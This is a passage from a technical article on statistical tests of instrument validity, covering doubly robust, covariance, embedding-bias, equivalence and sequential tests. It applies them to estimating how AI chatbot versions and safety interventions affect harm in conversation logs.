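Huber and Kueck also suggest reversing the burden of proof. The test then starts from the hypothesis that the violation exceeds a chosen threshold, and a significant result rules out violations that large. This suits a safety team better than the usual test, which a log can pass just because it is small. Even if the average score in the invented log were exactly zero, the company could rule out only average differences above about 0.07 points. That is barely enough to exclude an effect the size of the calmer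 tone's in the first section, which lowers harm by 0.08.

### Why one correct model is enough

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts the overall harm rate of 0.8125% for every conversation. Then μ₁ − μ₀ is always zero, but if p is right, the corrections alone average exactly −0.2325 points. If instead the outcome model is right and the route model wrongly gives p = 1/2 for everyone, actual harm matches the predictions on average within each group. The corrections then average zero whatever their weights, and the estimate is again −0.2325 points. With both mistakes, the estimate is −0.265 points, the overall difference in harm between the two versions.

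A little algebra gives the general rule. With a hat for each model's prediction and no hat for the true value, the error in the average score is the average of

(p̂ − p) × [ (μ̂₁ − μ₁) ÷ p̂ + (μ̂₀ − μ₀) ÷ (1 − p̂) ].

Every term is the product of an error in the route model and an error in the outcome model. If either model is exactly right, the expression is zero, which is what "doubly robust" means. If both are slightly wrong, the result is the product of two small numbers.

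Suppose the company in the invented example logged distress. Harm would then be independent of the route given distress and the intervention, so the correct average score would be zero. If both models ignored distress, the average would be −0.2325. If both used distress well enough to remove nine tenths of their errors, the average would be off by 0.003 points, compared with 0.023 for the outcome model without the corrections. With ten million conversations and models no better than these, the outcome model's error would be 3.5 standard errors, enough to reject a true hypothesis, while the doubly robust score's error would be less than half a standard error.

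This insensitivity is called Neyman orthogonality, which means that at the true models, the derivative of the average score with respect to a small error in either one is zero. It matters because the errors of machine-learning models shrink slowly as data grows. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of conversations, and the bias has to shrink faster. Since the bias is a product of the two models' errors, it is enough for each model's typical error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 times as much data, the standard error falls by a factor of 100, but each model's error need only fall by slightly more than a factor of ten. Huber and Kueck's formal condition limits the product, so the outcome model's error can shrink more slowly if the route model's error shrinks quickly enough.

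Huber and Kueck's average needs only one good model, but their p-value needs both models to be improving. *On doubly robust inference for double machine learning* (Dukes, Vansteelandt and Whitney, 2022) examines what happens when only one model approaches the truth. The bias still disappears eventually, but only as fast as that model's error, which usually shrinks more slowly than the standard error. The test can therefore reject too often even in a very large log.

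Dukes and colleagues offer a remedy for a simpler setting, in which the treatment shifts the outcome by the same amount for everyone. They fit two further models to the systematic errors of the original models, use them to estimate the bias, and subtract it. Tests are then valid if either original model approaches the truth. When only one does, however, the estimate can be sensitive to small changes in the process that generates the data.

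### Differences that cancel out

An average can be zero because the route makes no difference, or because it raises harm for some users and lowers it for others. Suppose, in a variant of the invented example, that version B's script for the special mode is worse than version A's and adds 0.58 points to the harm of everyone who receives it. Harm with the intervention would then be 0.51 points higher under B, while harm without it would still be 0.34 points lower. Each difference is more than six standard errors from zero, but their weighted average is zero, so the test would usually pass.

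Huber and Kueck propose two remedies. One is to average the square of μ₁ − μ₀, since squares cannot cancel. But if the route makes no difference, every true squared difference is zero, and the usual theory has no variation from which to calculate a standard error. They therefore add random noise with mean zero to each squared difference. More noise brings the rate of false rejections closer to the intended level but makes real differences harder to detect.

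The squared test is not doubly robust. It uses no route model, so nothing corrects the outcome model if its errors differ between the two versions. The test also adds noise, whose standard deviation Huber and Kueck set to 500/n in their simulations. Under that rule, the squared difference in the original invented example would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, although the simple average is 5.4 standard errors from zero. The rule suited outcomes that vary by whole units, and a team studying rare harm would have to choose much smaller noise.

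The other remedy is to look for subgroups where the routes differ. The analyst splits the log in half at random, calculates the scores in one half, and uses a machine-learning method to find which covariates predict them. The analyst then tests the average score in each subgroup using the other half. Without the split, the search would pick out subgroups where chance had produced a large difference, and the test would count that difference as evidence. In the variant above, if the subgroups were defined by intervention status, both differences would be more than four standard errors from zero, even with half the data.

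Because this tests several subgroups at once, Huber and Kueck divide the significance level by the number of subgroups (the Bonferroni correction). They also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly multiplies the scores by random numbers to estimate how large the biggest subgroup difference would be by chance.

### How the tests perform

Huber and Kueck simulated data with 50 covariates and tested at the 10% level, so a perfect test would reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The treatment raises the outcome by 1. To confound the treatment, they added an unlogged variable that affects both treatment and outcome. To make the instrument invalid, they let it change the outcome directly by 0.1. In a second set of simulations, the violations had opposite signs for different covariate values and cancelled out on average. Each figure is the share of 1,000 runs in which the test rejected the hypothesis.

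| | Average, n = 1,000 | Average, n = 4,000 | Squared, n = 1,000 | Squared, n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 15.1% | 13.5% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Confounded treatment | 65.7% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Direct effect of 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 18.6% | 100% |
| Confounding that cancels | 13.9% | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct effect that cancels | 14.3% | 12.0% | 67.8% | 99.5% |
| Both, cancelling | 13.9% | 18.8% | 100% | 100% |

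The average test rejects true hypotheses somewhat too often, and it almost never detects violations that cancel out. The squared test has better results on both counts, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The reported standard errors imply that, at 4,000 observations, the run without violations used about four times as much added noise as the runs with a confounded treatment or a direct effect in the first set. The 9.1% and the 100% therefore seem to come from different settings of the test.

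The subgroup search needed more data. With the Bonferroni correction, it rejected in 36.5% of runs at 4,000 observations and 86.7% at 12,000 when confounding varied with the covariates. When there was no violation, it still rejected in about 15–16% of runs. One version of the bootstrap, which sums the squared subgroup differences, raised this rate to about 25%.

A direct effect is much easier to detect in these simulations than in a harm log. The simulated direct effect of 0.1 equals the standard deviation of the random noise in the outcome, while the calmer tone's effect in the invented example is less than a hundredth of the standard deviation of the harm label. The power of 100% at 1,000 observations is therefore a poor guide to how many conversations a company would need.

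Huber and Kueck apply the test to 143,410 married mothers from the 1980 US census. The instrument is whether a mother's first two children are the same sex, which makes a third child more likely because many parents want both a boy and a girl. The treatment is having at least three children, and the outcome is weeks worked per year. The covariates are the mother's age, her age at her first birth, and the father's age and income, with powers and interactions to allow for curved relationships.

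With family size and the covariates fixed, mothers of same-sex pairs worked 0.22 weeks more on average (standard error 0.11, p = 0.05). The squared test gave an estimate of 0.5 (standard error 0.02, p practically zero). If that estimate is accurate, the typical difference is about 0.7 weeks, three times the average, which suggests that the difference varies a lot between families. But errors in the outcome model would also inflate the squared test's estimate, and this test has no second model to correct them.

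The subgroup search selected the father's income. The difference was 0.33 weeks in the upper half of incomes, with a p-value of 0.03, and 0.08 weeks in the lower half, which is compatible with zero. After correction for testing two groups, the p-value was between 0.06 and 0.08. Unless one trusts the squared test, the evidence against independence is therefore moderate, even though the sample is far larger than in most studies.

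### Multiplying what two models leave unexplained

Shah and Peters (2019) propose a simpler statistic in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. To apply it to routing, an analyst would fit one model to predict the route from the intervention and covariates, and another to predict harm from the same variables. For each conversation, the analyst would multiply the two models' residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values, and then average the products. If harm is independent of the route given the intervention and covariates, the average should be near zero.

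The test is robust because the two models' errors affect it mainly through their product. Each residual is noise plus its model's error, so the product of the two residuals has four parts. The part that multiplies noise by noise averages zero under conditional independence, and the two parts that multiply noise by a model's error also tend to cancel over many conversations. The remaining part is one model's error times the other's, and the test is valid if the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

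The generalised covariance measure does not divide by p, so conversations with an unusual route cannot get huge weights. It weights each group by p(1 − p), which is largest where both routes are common. In the invented example, the statistic is about −5.7, slightly further from zero than the doubly robust score's −5.4. But the test has power only if the average covariance between the residuals is not zero. In the variant with the worse script, the two differences would almost cancel again, so the result would be less than one standard error from zero.

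Shah and Peters recommend fitting the models and calculating residuals on the same data, because prediction errors are usually smaller on data the models were fitted to and the test stays closer to its intended rate of false rejections. They use separate data mainly to prove results about power. They also prove that no test of conditional independence can be valid for every possible distribution and still detect dependence.

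### Combining the average and the square

Apfel and colleagues wanted a test that needs no added noise and whose statistic follows a normal distribution whether or not independence holds. Their revised score adds a corrected version of the squared difference to the doubly robust score. Its average estimates

average of (μ₁ − μ₀)² + average of (μ₁ − μ₀),

which is zero if the route makes no difference. Small errors in the models again have only a second-order effect.

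The sum depends on the units of the outcome, because it adds a squared quantity to an unsquared one. If version B lowered a severity score by exactly one point for everyone, the sum would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the test would have no power. With harm recorded as 0 or 1, the differences are a fraction of a percentage point and their squares are negligible, so the test is almost the same as the average test. In the variant with the worse script, the result would be about 0.04 standard errors from zero. If the company recorded harm as 0 or 100, the same log would give about 2.7 standard errors. Anyone using this score on rare harms should choose the units before seeing the results.

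### Comparing real data with generated data

*Double Generative Adversarial Networks for Conditional Independence Testing* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a test designed to detect changes that leave the average outcome the same. The test applies many transformations to the variables, calculates a generalised covariance measure for each pair of transformed variables, and takes the largest. Two neural networks that learn to generate realistic data supply the expected values, and their errors are multiplied together, as in the doubly robust score.

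Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* that this test still misses some kinds of dependence. Their own test trains one network to generate routes and another to generate outcomes, each from the variables held fixed. Because the networks work separately, the generated routes and outcomes are independent given those variables. The test then measures the distance between the distributions of the real and generated data, which is zero only if the two are the same. With enough data and accurate networks, it can therefore detect any dependence. It stays valid if the product of the two networks' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. An earlier test used only one network, whose error had to shrink that fast by itself, which is impossible even in a simple linear regression.

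This machinery adds little when the route and the harm label are both yes-or-no, because two probabilities fully describe what it would generate. It would be more useful if the outcome were a severity score, several kinds of harm at once, or an embedding of the user's later messages.

### Predicting the route from the outcome

In *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects*, Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess (2025) reverse the question and ask whether outcomes help to predict the treatment. For routing, this means asking whether knowing that a conversation was harmful helps an analyst guess which version handled it. In the invented example, a conversation without the intervention has a 33% chance of being from version B, but only a 25% chance if it was harmful.

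The method first trains a model to predict the route from the outcome, the intervention and the covariates. It then treats this prediction as the outcome and estimates how much the prediction differs between the routes, for instance with the doubly robust score. If the prediction model is accurate, the true difference is never negative. The difference is proportional to how much the outcome changes the prediction, and both increases and decreases in harm change it. Differences in harm of opposite sign therefore add up instead of cancelling, so it is enough to test for a positive value.

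Athey and colleagues split the data into thirds, using one to train the prediction model, one to fit the other models and one to run the test. With a perfect prediction model, the statistic in the original invented example would be about 3.7, compared with 5.4 from the simple average. It is lower mostly because only a third of the log is left for the test. In the variant with the worse script, the statistic would be about 5.3, where the simple average is zero.

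Under independence, the variance of these statistics shrinks to zero, as it does for the squared difference, and adding random noise again fixes the problem. The noise must be very small when harms are rare. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would reduce the 3.7 to 0.9. The errors of the models for the assignment and for the predicted route must also shrink faster than n^(−1/4). A poor model for predicting the route from the outcome reduces power but does not cause false rejections.

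If the assignment probabilities are known, the analyst can use an even safer test. The analyst measures how well the outcomes predict the actual routes, then repeats the measurement many times with routes drawn at random from the known probabilities. The test rejects conditional independence if the outcomes predict the actual routes better than nearly all of the random ones. Its rate of false rejections is correct at any sample size, without assuming anything about how well any model learns.

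A company that randomised its routing could use this version of the test directly to check whether the route affects harm at all. To test independence with the intervention held fixed, it would have to draw routes from p, which it knows exactly only if it knows how likely each version was to intervene on each message.

In the main simulations, at the 5% level, the test with known probabilities rejected true null hypotheses in 3–6% of runs. The doubly robust version rejected them in up to 15% of runs with 500 observations and 30 outcomes, but this fell to 8% with 2,000 observations. When effects averaged zero but varied between people, it detected them in 56% of runs with 500 observations and five outcomes, while a conventional regression test detected them in 5%. When the average effect was not zero, the conventional test detected effects in 99% of runs, compared with 83% for the doubly robust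 version.

Comparisons with the generalised covariance measure show the same trade-off in smaller samples. With 200 observations, one outcome and a non-zero average effect, that measure rejected conditional independence in 99% of runs and the doubly robust test in 71%. When there was an effect but it averaged zero, the covariance measure rejected in 3% of runs and the doubly robust test in 14%. But the doubly robust test also rejected in 13% of runs with no effect, so it had hardly any advantage at this sample size. A test of the average is therefore the better choice for a team that expects one version to be uniformly safer. Predicting the route is worth the extra data it needs if the versions may help some users and harm others.

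All these tests assume a log of fixed size, but a company's log grows every day. *Sequential* tests let an analyst check the results repeatedly as data arrive without raising the overall risk of a false rejection. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) develops one such test. Applied to routing, it would compare how well a model predicts harm when given the real routes and when given routes drawn at random from an estimate of p. If the model has learned to ignore the route, swapping the routes hardly changes its predictions, so errors in the estimate of p hardly matter. The bias is again the product of two terms, the error in the estimate of p and the model's remaining dependence on the route.

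## How far can such a test be trusted on conversation logs?

The tests in the previous section work only if their models predict well enough. Shah and Peters prove that every useful test needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose the covariates vary continuously, and a test falsely rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence holds. Then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence fails, so it detects dependence no better than ignoring the log and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

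### How independence can look like dependence

A hypothetical log records the time of each request to the millisecond. In even milliseconds, 60% of requests go to version B and 0.8% of conversations turn out harmful. In odd milliseconds, 40% go to version B and 1.2% turn out harmful. Within any one millisecond, route and harm are independent, so the hypothesis is true. But a test that assumes risk changes smoothly over the day would average the odd and even milliseconds and measure 1.04% harm under version A and 0.96% under version B, the same 0.08-point gap that the calmer tone produces in the first section.

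An analyst who suspected this pattern could check for it, but the pattern could instead alternate every microsecond. For any test and sample size, some patterns alternate too quickly for the test to detect. A test that can detect the calmer tone will therefore also reject the null hypothesis in some logs where the route makes no difference.

Shah and Peters's proof encodes the route in the last digits of a covariate. The data look almost unchanged, but the covariate now determines the route, so the route can't add information about harm. The theorem applies even when route and harm are yes-or-no, because only the covariates need to be continuous. If the covariates, such as plan and region, take only a few values, the analyst can split the log by those values and run an ordinary independence test in each group. This doesn't work for prompts, whose embeddings contain hundreds of continuous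 numbers and rarely repeat.

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. For any one distribution, their rate of false rejections approaches 5% as the data grow, but how much data this takes depends on the distribution. The t-test for an average has only this weaker guarantee, yet it eventually detects any non-zero average. Until September 2026, nobody knew whether a test of conditional independence could do the same. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that none can. Every test with the weaker guarantee detects some forms of dependence barely more than 5% of the time, however large the log becomes.

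More encouragingly, Sutherland also proves that some tests keep the weaker guarantee and eventually detect all dependence above a threshold the analyst chooses. The threshold has to stay fixed, because lowering it towards zero as the log grows would make the test reject some true hypotheses. The result gives no estimate of how large the log must be. In practice, a company has to assume that similar prompts at similar times carry similar risks, and it should decide in advance how large a violation it wants to detect.

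### When the company knows the probabilities

The theorem does not apply if the analyst knows the chance of each route given everything the test holds fixed. The analyst can then use a conditional randomization test, which *CRT* (2026) sets out step by step. Athey and colleagues' test with known probabilities, from the previous section, is one example. A simpler version counts the harmful conversations on version B, then counts them again after each of 999 random redraws of the routes from the known probabilities. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 counts, including the real one, that are at least as extreme as the real one. If harm does not depend on the route, the real routes are one more draw from the same probabilities, so a test at the 5% level falsely rejects at most 5% of the time at any sample size.

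This holds for any statistic, including one from a complex machine-learning model, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) explains. The choice of statistic affects only the test's power. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) recommends a statistic based on a model of how the outcome depends on the treatment and covariates.

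A company that assigns routes at random knows the routing probabilities. The test in question also holds the intervention fixed, however, and this changes the probabilities. Let e be the chance that a request with given covariates goes to version B, and let a and b be the chances that versions A and B would intervene on it. By Bayes' rule,

P(Z=1 | D=1, X) = e × b ÷ [e × b + (1 − e) × a]

P(Z=1 | D=0, X) = e × (1 − b) ÷ [e × (1 − b) + (1 − e) × (1 − a)].

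In the invented example, the routing probability e is 1/2 and the trigger probabilities a and b are 0.2 and 0.6, which gives the 3/4 and 1/3 used in the previous section. The company therefore needs a and b as well as e.

Redrawing routes from e alone would be a mistake, because the test would reject a true hypothesis practically every time. With 100,000 conversations on each route, 1,050 of those without the intervention are harmful across both routes. If harm did not depend on the route, about 350 of these would be on version B. Redraws at 50:50 would put about 525 there, with a standard deviation of 16.

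If the log holds everything the trigger uses, the company can find a and b by rerunning both versions' triggers on the stored requests. Otherwise it has to estimate them, and the test is no longer exact. Under fixed rules, a and b are always 0 or 1, so for a message on which only one version intervenes, the formulas also give 0 or 1. Every redraw then returns the real route, and the conversation contributes nothing to the test. Huber and Kueck point out that an analyst can still test the cases where both routes are possible, with some loss of power.

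### What an embedding leaves out

Analysts can't hold a prompt fixed word for word, so they usually hold its embedding fixed instead. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, show how this can make a true hypothesis look false. They study a close relative of the generalised covariance measure, which predicts two variables from the embedding and correlates the residuals. If route and harm are independent given the full text, the size of the correlation that remains is

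|λ| × √(R²(route) × R²(harm)).

R²(route) is the share of the residual variation in the route that the full text would explain, and R²(harm) is the same share for harm. λ is the correlation between what the embedding misses about the route and what it misses about harm. The bias disappears if the embedding keeps everything that helps predict the route, or everything that helps predict harm. It also disappears if λ is zero.

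Suppose, in the invented example, that the full prompt shows whether a user is distressed but its embedding captures only the topic. Among users without the intervention, distress explains 3.3% of the variation in the route and 0.9% of the variation in harm, and λ is −1. The remaining correlation between route and harm is only 0.017, but with 100,000 conversations on each route it is about six standard errors from zero. The test would reject, even though harm is independent of the route given the full prompt and the intervention.

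The load balancer ignores the prompt, but the prompt can still predict the route among users who did not receive the intervention. This happens because the intervention is a collider, meaning that both the prompt and the route affect whether a user receives it. In this group, 40% of calm users were on version B, compared with only 22% of distressed users.

The trigger probabilities solve this problem too. If the analyst includes e, a and b among the covariates, the rest of the prompt can't improve the prediction of the route. R²(route) is then zero, so there is no bias even if the embedding misses information about harm. The model that predicts the route still has to use these numbers correctly, for example through the formulas above.

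Thams and Lundborg tried the test on text constructed so that the hypothesis was true. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, write a reader's comment on each of 3,000 newsgroup posts and, in a separate call, a newsletter summary of the same post. Only the post connected the two texts, so their sentiments were independent given the post. The correlation between the sentiments was 0.516 without adjustment, and 0.215 and 0.232 after adjustment for embeddings from two standard text encoders. The test rejected this true hypothesis with every embedding.

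Even controlling for a summary of Qwen's own internal states as it read the post left a correlation of about the same size. Either these summaries lacked the necessary information, or 3,000 posts were too few for the regressions to extract it. The post strongly influenced both sentiments, so the bias was much larger than it would be for a route that is mostly random. But a routing log can have many more than 3,000 conversations, so a much smaller bias could be detected.

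Trying a richer embedding gives only a lower bound on how much the original one misses. In Thams and Lundborg's experiments, richer embeddings revealed almost none of what was missing. Getting the same result from two embeddings is therefore weak evidence that little is missing.

Their remedy is to set a tolerance before testing, an upper limit on √(R²(route) × R²(harm)). The test then rejects only if the correlation exceeds the tolerance by more than chance would explain. In their example, the analyst assumes that predicting each variable from the embedding instead of the full text raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by at most 10%. This gives a tolerance of 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.091. If the observed correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, the ordinary test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁸, but the tolerant test gives 0.07.

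The tolerance is hard to choose. Thams and Lundborg could calculate the right one in the experiment because they had Qwen write 20 more comments and summaries for each post. With the tolerance set to the true bias, the test rejected a true hypothesis about 5% of the time. With half the true value of √(R² × R²), it rejected almost as often as the ordinary test. With the full value, it never rejected a true hypothesis, but it detected only the strongest dependence.

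In the invented example, a tolerance of about 0.013 would be enough to prevent a rejection, which means squared errors only about 1.3% larger than those from the full text. Few companies could honestly claim that their embedding comes closer to the full text than that, so a rejection that depends on an embedding is weak evidence of anything other than the embedding's imperfection.

Identical texts avoid the problem. Thams and Lundborg also study 49,050 Reddit replies to 18,743 comments, where they can compare replies to the same comment and shuffle one variable among them. A company could do this with conversations that open with the same message, such as a prompt suggested by the app. It would shuffle routes among conversations with the same opening and intervention status, provided their routing and trigger probabilities also matched. But people in distress probably seldom begin with a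 suggested prompt, so the test would miss the conversations that matter most.

### How many conversations a test needs

A valid test can still miss a violation when harm is rare. For the invented example, the table gives the number of conversations needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level. The middle column assumes equal numbers of conversations from each version. The right-hand column allows for the versions' different intervention rates.

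| Harm under A and B | Conversations compared, per version | Conversations routed to each version |
|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention: 0.9875% and 0.65% | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| With the intervention: 0.775% and 0.70% | 204,000 | 700,000 |
| Without the intervention: 0.9875% and 0.9075% | 230,000 | 430,000 |

The last row shows a difference of 0.08 points, which is the size of the calmer tone's effect. This is about a quarter of the difference in the first row and takes about 20 times as many conversations to detect.

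The company could use a milder outcome that happens more often. If it were ten times as common as harm and differed between versions in the same proportion, the test would need about 1,000 conversations per version instead of the 11,000 in the first row. However, this outcome would not show a direct effect on serious harm alone.

When a log has very few harmful conversations, the usual standard errors are also unreliable, and a randomization test is safer. Suppose 12 conversations without the intervention were harmful, and each had a one-in-three chance of being routed to version B. If harm does not depend on the route, the chance that none of the 12 went to B is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%.

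### Making the company prove that the difference is small

A small log will usually pass the ordinary test whether or not the instrument is valid. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, criticise social scientists for treating a non-significant difference as evidence that two groups are alike, and note that some even take a p-value of 0.15 or 0.2 as a sign of good balance. This practice favours small samples and penalises large ones. In a study of Los Angeles voters whose polling places had moved, the sample was so large that trivial differences were statistically significant, so the researchers had to argue from the size of the differences instead.

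To address this, Hartman and Hidalgo reverse the burden of proof, as Huber and Kueck also suggest. In this equivalence test, the analyst states a range of differences too small to matter and has to show that the true difference lies inside it. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. A larger log makes the test easier to pass if the true difference is small, as *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) points out for a similar problem in economics.

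Suppose the invented log had only 5,000 conversations on each route, and the doubly robust score gave its true average difference of −0.2325 points. The standard error would be about 0.19, so the ordinary test would pass. But the 90% interval would run from about −0.55 to +0.08, so the reversed test could not rule out a difference of half a point, more than half the overall harm rate. Hartman and Hidalgo recommend reporting the smallest symmetric range that the data support, here about ±0.55 points, so that readers can judge it.

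The range should depend on how much error the company can accept in its final estimate. The Wald ratio magnifies a direct effect 2.5 times here, so a company that can accept an error of 0.1 points has to rule out direct effects above 0.04. If there is no true difference, it would need about a million conversations on each route to have an 80% chance of ruling them out. With 100,000 on each, even an observed difference of zero would be consistent with an error of about 0.18 points, more than a quarter of the true effect on compliers.

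Equivalence ranges are often given in standard deviations, which would mislead a team studying rare harm. The standard deviation of the harm label is about 9 percentage points, so a range of a tenth of a standard deviation would allow differences of up to 0.9 points, more than the overall harm rate of 0.81%.

*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) compares the two tests on simulated data, using a period before the treatment, when the true effect is zero. For one estimator, the ordinary test found no significant effect (p = 0.534), and the reversed test ruled out an effect as large as the real treatment's. For two others, the ordinary test found a significant effect, and the reversed test could not rule out a large one. The tests agreed here, but in a small log both can fail to reject, and only the reversed test's result then shows that the data are inconclusive.

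*A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) applies the same reversal to conditional independence, to limit how often an algorithm wrongly removes an arrow from a causal graph. Wrongly removing the arrow from route to harm is also the more dangerous mistake for a routing instrument. Even the reversed test can't detect a direct effect and confounding that cancel out, because it measures only their sum.

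### Faulty labels, repeat users and late covariates

Some errors in harm labels matter little. Thams and Lundborg show that replacing a tested variable with a summary of it can reduce the test's power but doesn't cause false rejections. A harm label is a summary of this kind if it makes the same errors on both routes. If the error rate differs between versions, the label creates a path from route to recorded harm.

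Suppose, in the invented example, that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations under version A and 0.2% under version B, perhaps because version B mentions helplines more often. Recorded harm would be about 1.04% under A and 0.88% under B, and the Wald ratio would be −0.41 instead of −0.66. False alarms are fairly easy to correct, because they are all among the flagged conversations. With 100,000 conversations on each route, reviewers who don't know the version could recheck all of the roughly 1,900 flagged conversations. Missed harm is harder to find, because it is among more than 198,000 unflagged conversations. The company would have to review a random sample from each version, preferably weighted towards conversations that seem risky.

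Conversations from the same user are not independent evidence. Suppose a load balancer keeps each user on one version, each user has ten conversations, and the harm labels of any two conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what an analyst would calculate from the number of conversations. A result that seemed to be 2.5 standard errors from zero would actually be 1.5. The analyst can correct this by adding up each user's scores and calculating the standard error from the users' totals.

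A randomization test should likewise redraw one route per user, applying Bayes' rule to all of that user's conversations together. Suppose a user has three conversations without the intervention, and in each the chance of intervening was 20% under version A and 60% under version B. If the decisions are otherwise independent, the chance that this user was on version B is 0.4³ ÷ (0.4³ + 0.8³), or 11%, compared with one in three if only one conversation is used. If the first conversation influences what the user writes in the next, it is safer to test only the first.

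Covariates recorded after routing can hide a direct effect. Huber and Kueck's theorem requires that the intervention does not affect the covariates, and a similar problem arises when the route affects them. Suppose, in another invented log, that 50% of conversations become heated under version A but only 40% under version B, because B's tone is calmer. If 1.2% of heated conversations and 0.4% of the others are harmful, harm is 0.80% under A and 0.72% under B. An analyst who includes heatedness as a covariate would find no difference between the routes and wrongly conclude that the tone has no effect.

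To avoid this, the analyst should use only values that existed when the company assigned the route. Databases often overwrite old values, so an account's current risk score, for example, may already reflect the harmful conversation that the analyst is trying to explain.

### Checking a log as it grows

A team that tests every week on a live dashboard and stops at the first significant result raises its risk of a false positive. If there were no real effect, an ordinary test run at the 5% level at ten equally spaced times would give at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Sequential tests, also called anytime-valid tests, avoid this problem.

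*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) builds such a test from a betting game. The analyst starts with one unit of play money and bets against independence as the data arrive. If independence holds, the bets are fair, so the money is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20 (Ville's inequality). The analyst can therefore check the total at any time, and rejects independence if the total reaches 20.

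In the invented example, the analyst could bet on which version each harmful conversation without the intervention is on. Under independence, a third of these conversations would be on version B. An analyst who expects only a quarter could multiply the money by 0.75 for each one on version B and by 1.125 for each one on version A. This bet is fair under independence because 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 1.125 = 1. In the log, about 25% are on version B, and the money would typically reach 20 after about 170 harmful conversations, or roughly 16,000 conversations on each route. An analyst who guessed the share badly would need more conversations.

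The guarantee depends on knowing that the share under independence is exactly a third. If the company estimated a third but the true share were 30%, an analyst who adjusted the bets to the data would reach 20 after about 1,200 harmful conversations, even though harm did not depend on the route. He and Sutherland warn that an endless stream of data requires an especially accurate estimate, because a powerful test will eventually detect the error. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* also offers no exact guarantee when the company has to estimate the probabilities.

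He and Sutherland's method estimates the quantities it needs as the data arrive and lowers the payoffs to compensate for estimation errors. In their experiments, it made far fewer false rejections than earlier sequential tests, but its guarantee is exact only if the analyst can calculate the exact expected payoff under independence. A company that has to estimate its trigger probabilities might do better to choose a few test dates in advance and divide the significance level among them. Dividing a 5% level among twelve monthly tests would give each a level of about 0.4%.

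## Can other logged variables reveal unmeasured channels?

The tests so far use only the route, the intervention, harm and the covariates, and none of them can distinguish a calmer tone from a stronger confounder. But a log also contains negative controls, which are variables that should have no connection with the route, or with harm, if the instrument is valid. Finding such a connection counts against the instrument.

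Danieli and colleagues surveyed highly cited papers that used instruments and appeared in top economics journals between 2013 and 2023. They found that 51% reported some test that could have discredited the instrument. Of the papers with such a test, 75% checked that the instrument was unrelated to some other variable, and 24% checked that the outcome was unrelated to some other variable. Many relied on little evidence, with 35% using only one control variable.

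### Two kinds of negative control

A negative control outcome replaces harm in the analysis, and the test is whether the route predicts it. One study of how Fox News affects voting used the channel's position in the local cable line-up as its instrument, because people watch low-numbered channels more. Cable companies might have given Fox News a low number in conservative areas, so the researchers checked whether its position was related to the Republican vote in 1996, twelve years before the election they studied. They found no evidence of a relationship.

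Let V be the unlogged factor that worries the analyst, such as local conservatism. Danieli and colleagues require that the instrument be valid when V is held fixed, and that any valid instrument be unrelated to V. The control variable N must be related to V, since otherwise it could not reveal the problem. N must also be independent of the route given V, so that only V could connect N to the route.

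A negative control instrument, N, takes the place of the route. A study of whether American food aid causes conflict used US wheat production as its instrument, because wheat is a staple of that aid. Weather affects wheat production and might also affect conflict. Orange production depends on similar weather, but oranges are not used as aid, so orange production should be unrelated to conflict once wheat production is held fixed. In general, N must be related to V given the route, and independent of harm given V and the route.

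Holding the real instrument fixed is essential, but only 24% of the surveyed papers with negative control instruments reported doing so. In the invented example, suppose the company randomly planned which version each user would get, but a last-minute server change moved a random fifth of each group to the other version. The plan itself affects nobody, yet harm is 0.89% among users planned for version A and 0.73% among those planned for B, because most of them got the planned version. With 100,000 users in each group, this difference is four standard errors, so a test that didn't hold the actual version fixed would reject a valid instrument. Among users who actually got version A, harm is 0.945% whichever version was planned.

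### Candidates in a routing log

| Logged variable | What it should be unrelated to | When the test would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the account's first assignment | Route | The user was already on one of the versions |
| Wording of the first message | Route | The user had already talked to that version |
| A planned route that was never carried out | Harm, among users with the same actual route | The company told users about the plan |
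| Next month's route | Harm, among users with the same current route | Harm affects the next assignment |
| Errors in medical facts | Route | The intervention also changes them |

A control is only useful if it is closely related to the suspected factor. Take the invented imbalance from the first section, where 48% of version A's users and 52% of version B's are distressed. Suppose the same users were distressed last month, before either version existed, and faced the same risks then as they would now without the intervention. Harm that month would be about 1.06% among A's users and 1.14% among B's. With 100,000 users on each route, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors. But if 60% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones mention low mood in their first message, the shares mentioning it would be 39.2% under A and 40.8% under B, a difference of seven standard errors.

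Using several controls can also reveal problems that a single control misses. Danieli and colleagues re-examined two published studies and found no problem in either with a single negative control outcome, but they rejected both designs as originally specified after using larger sets of controls.

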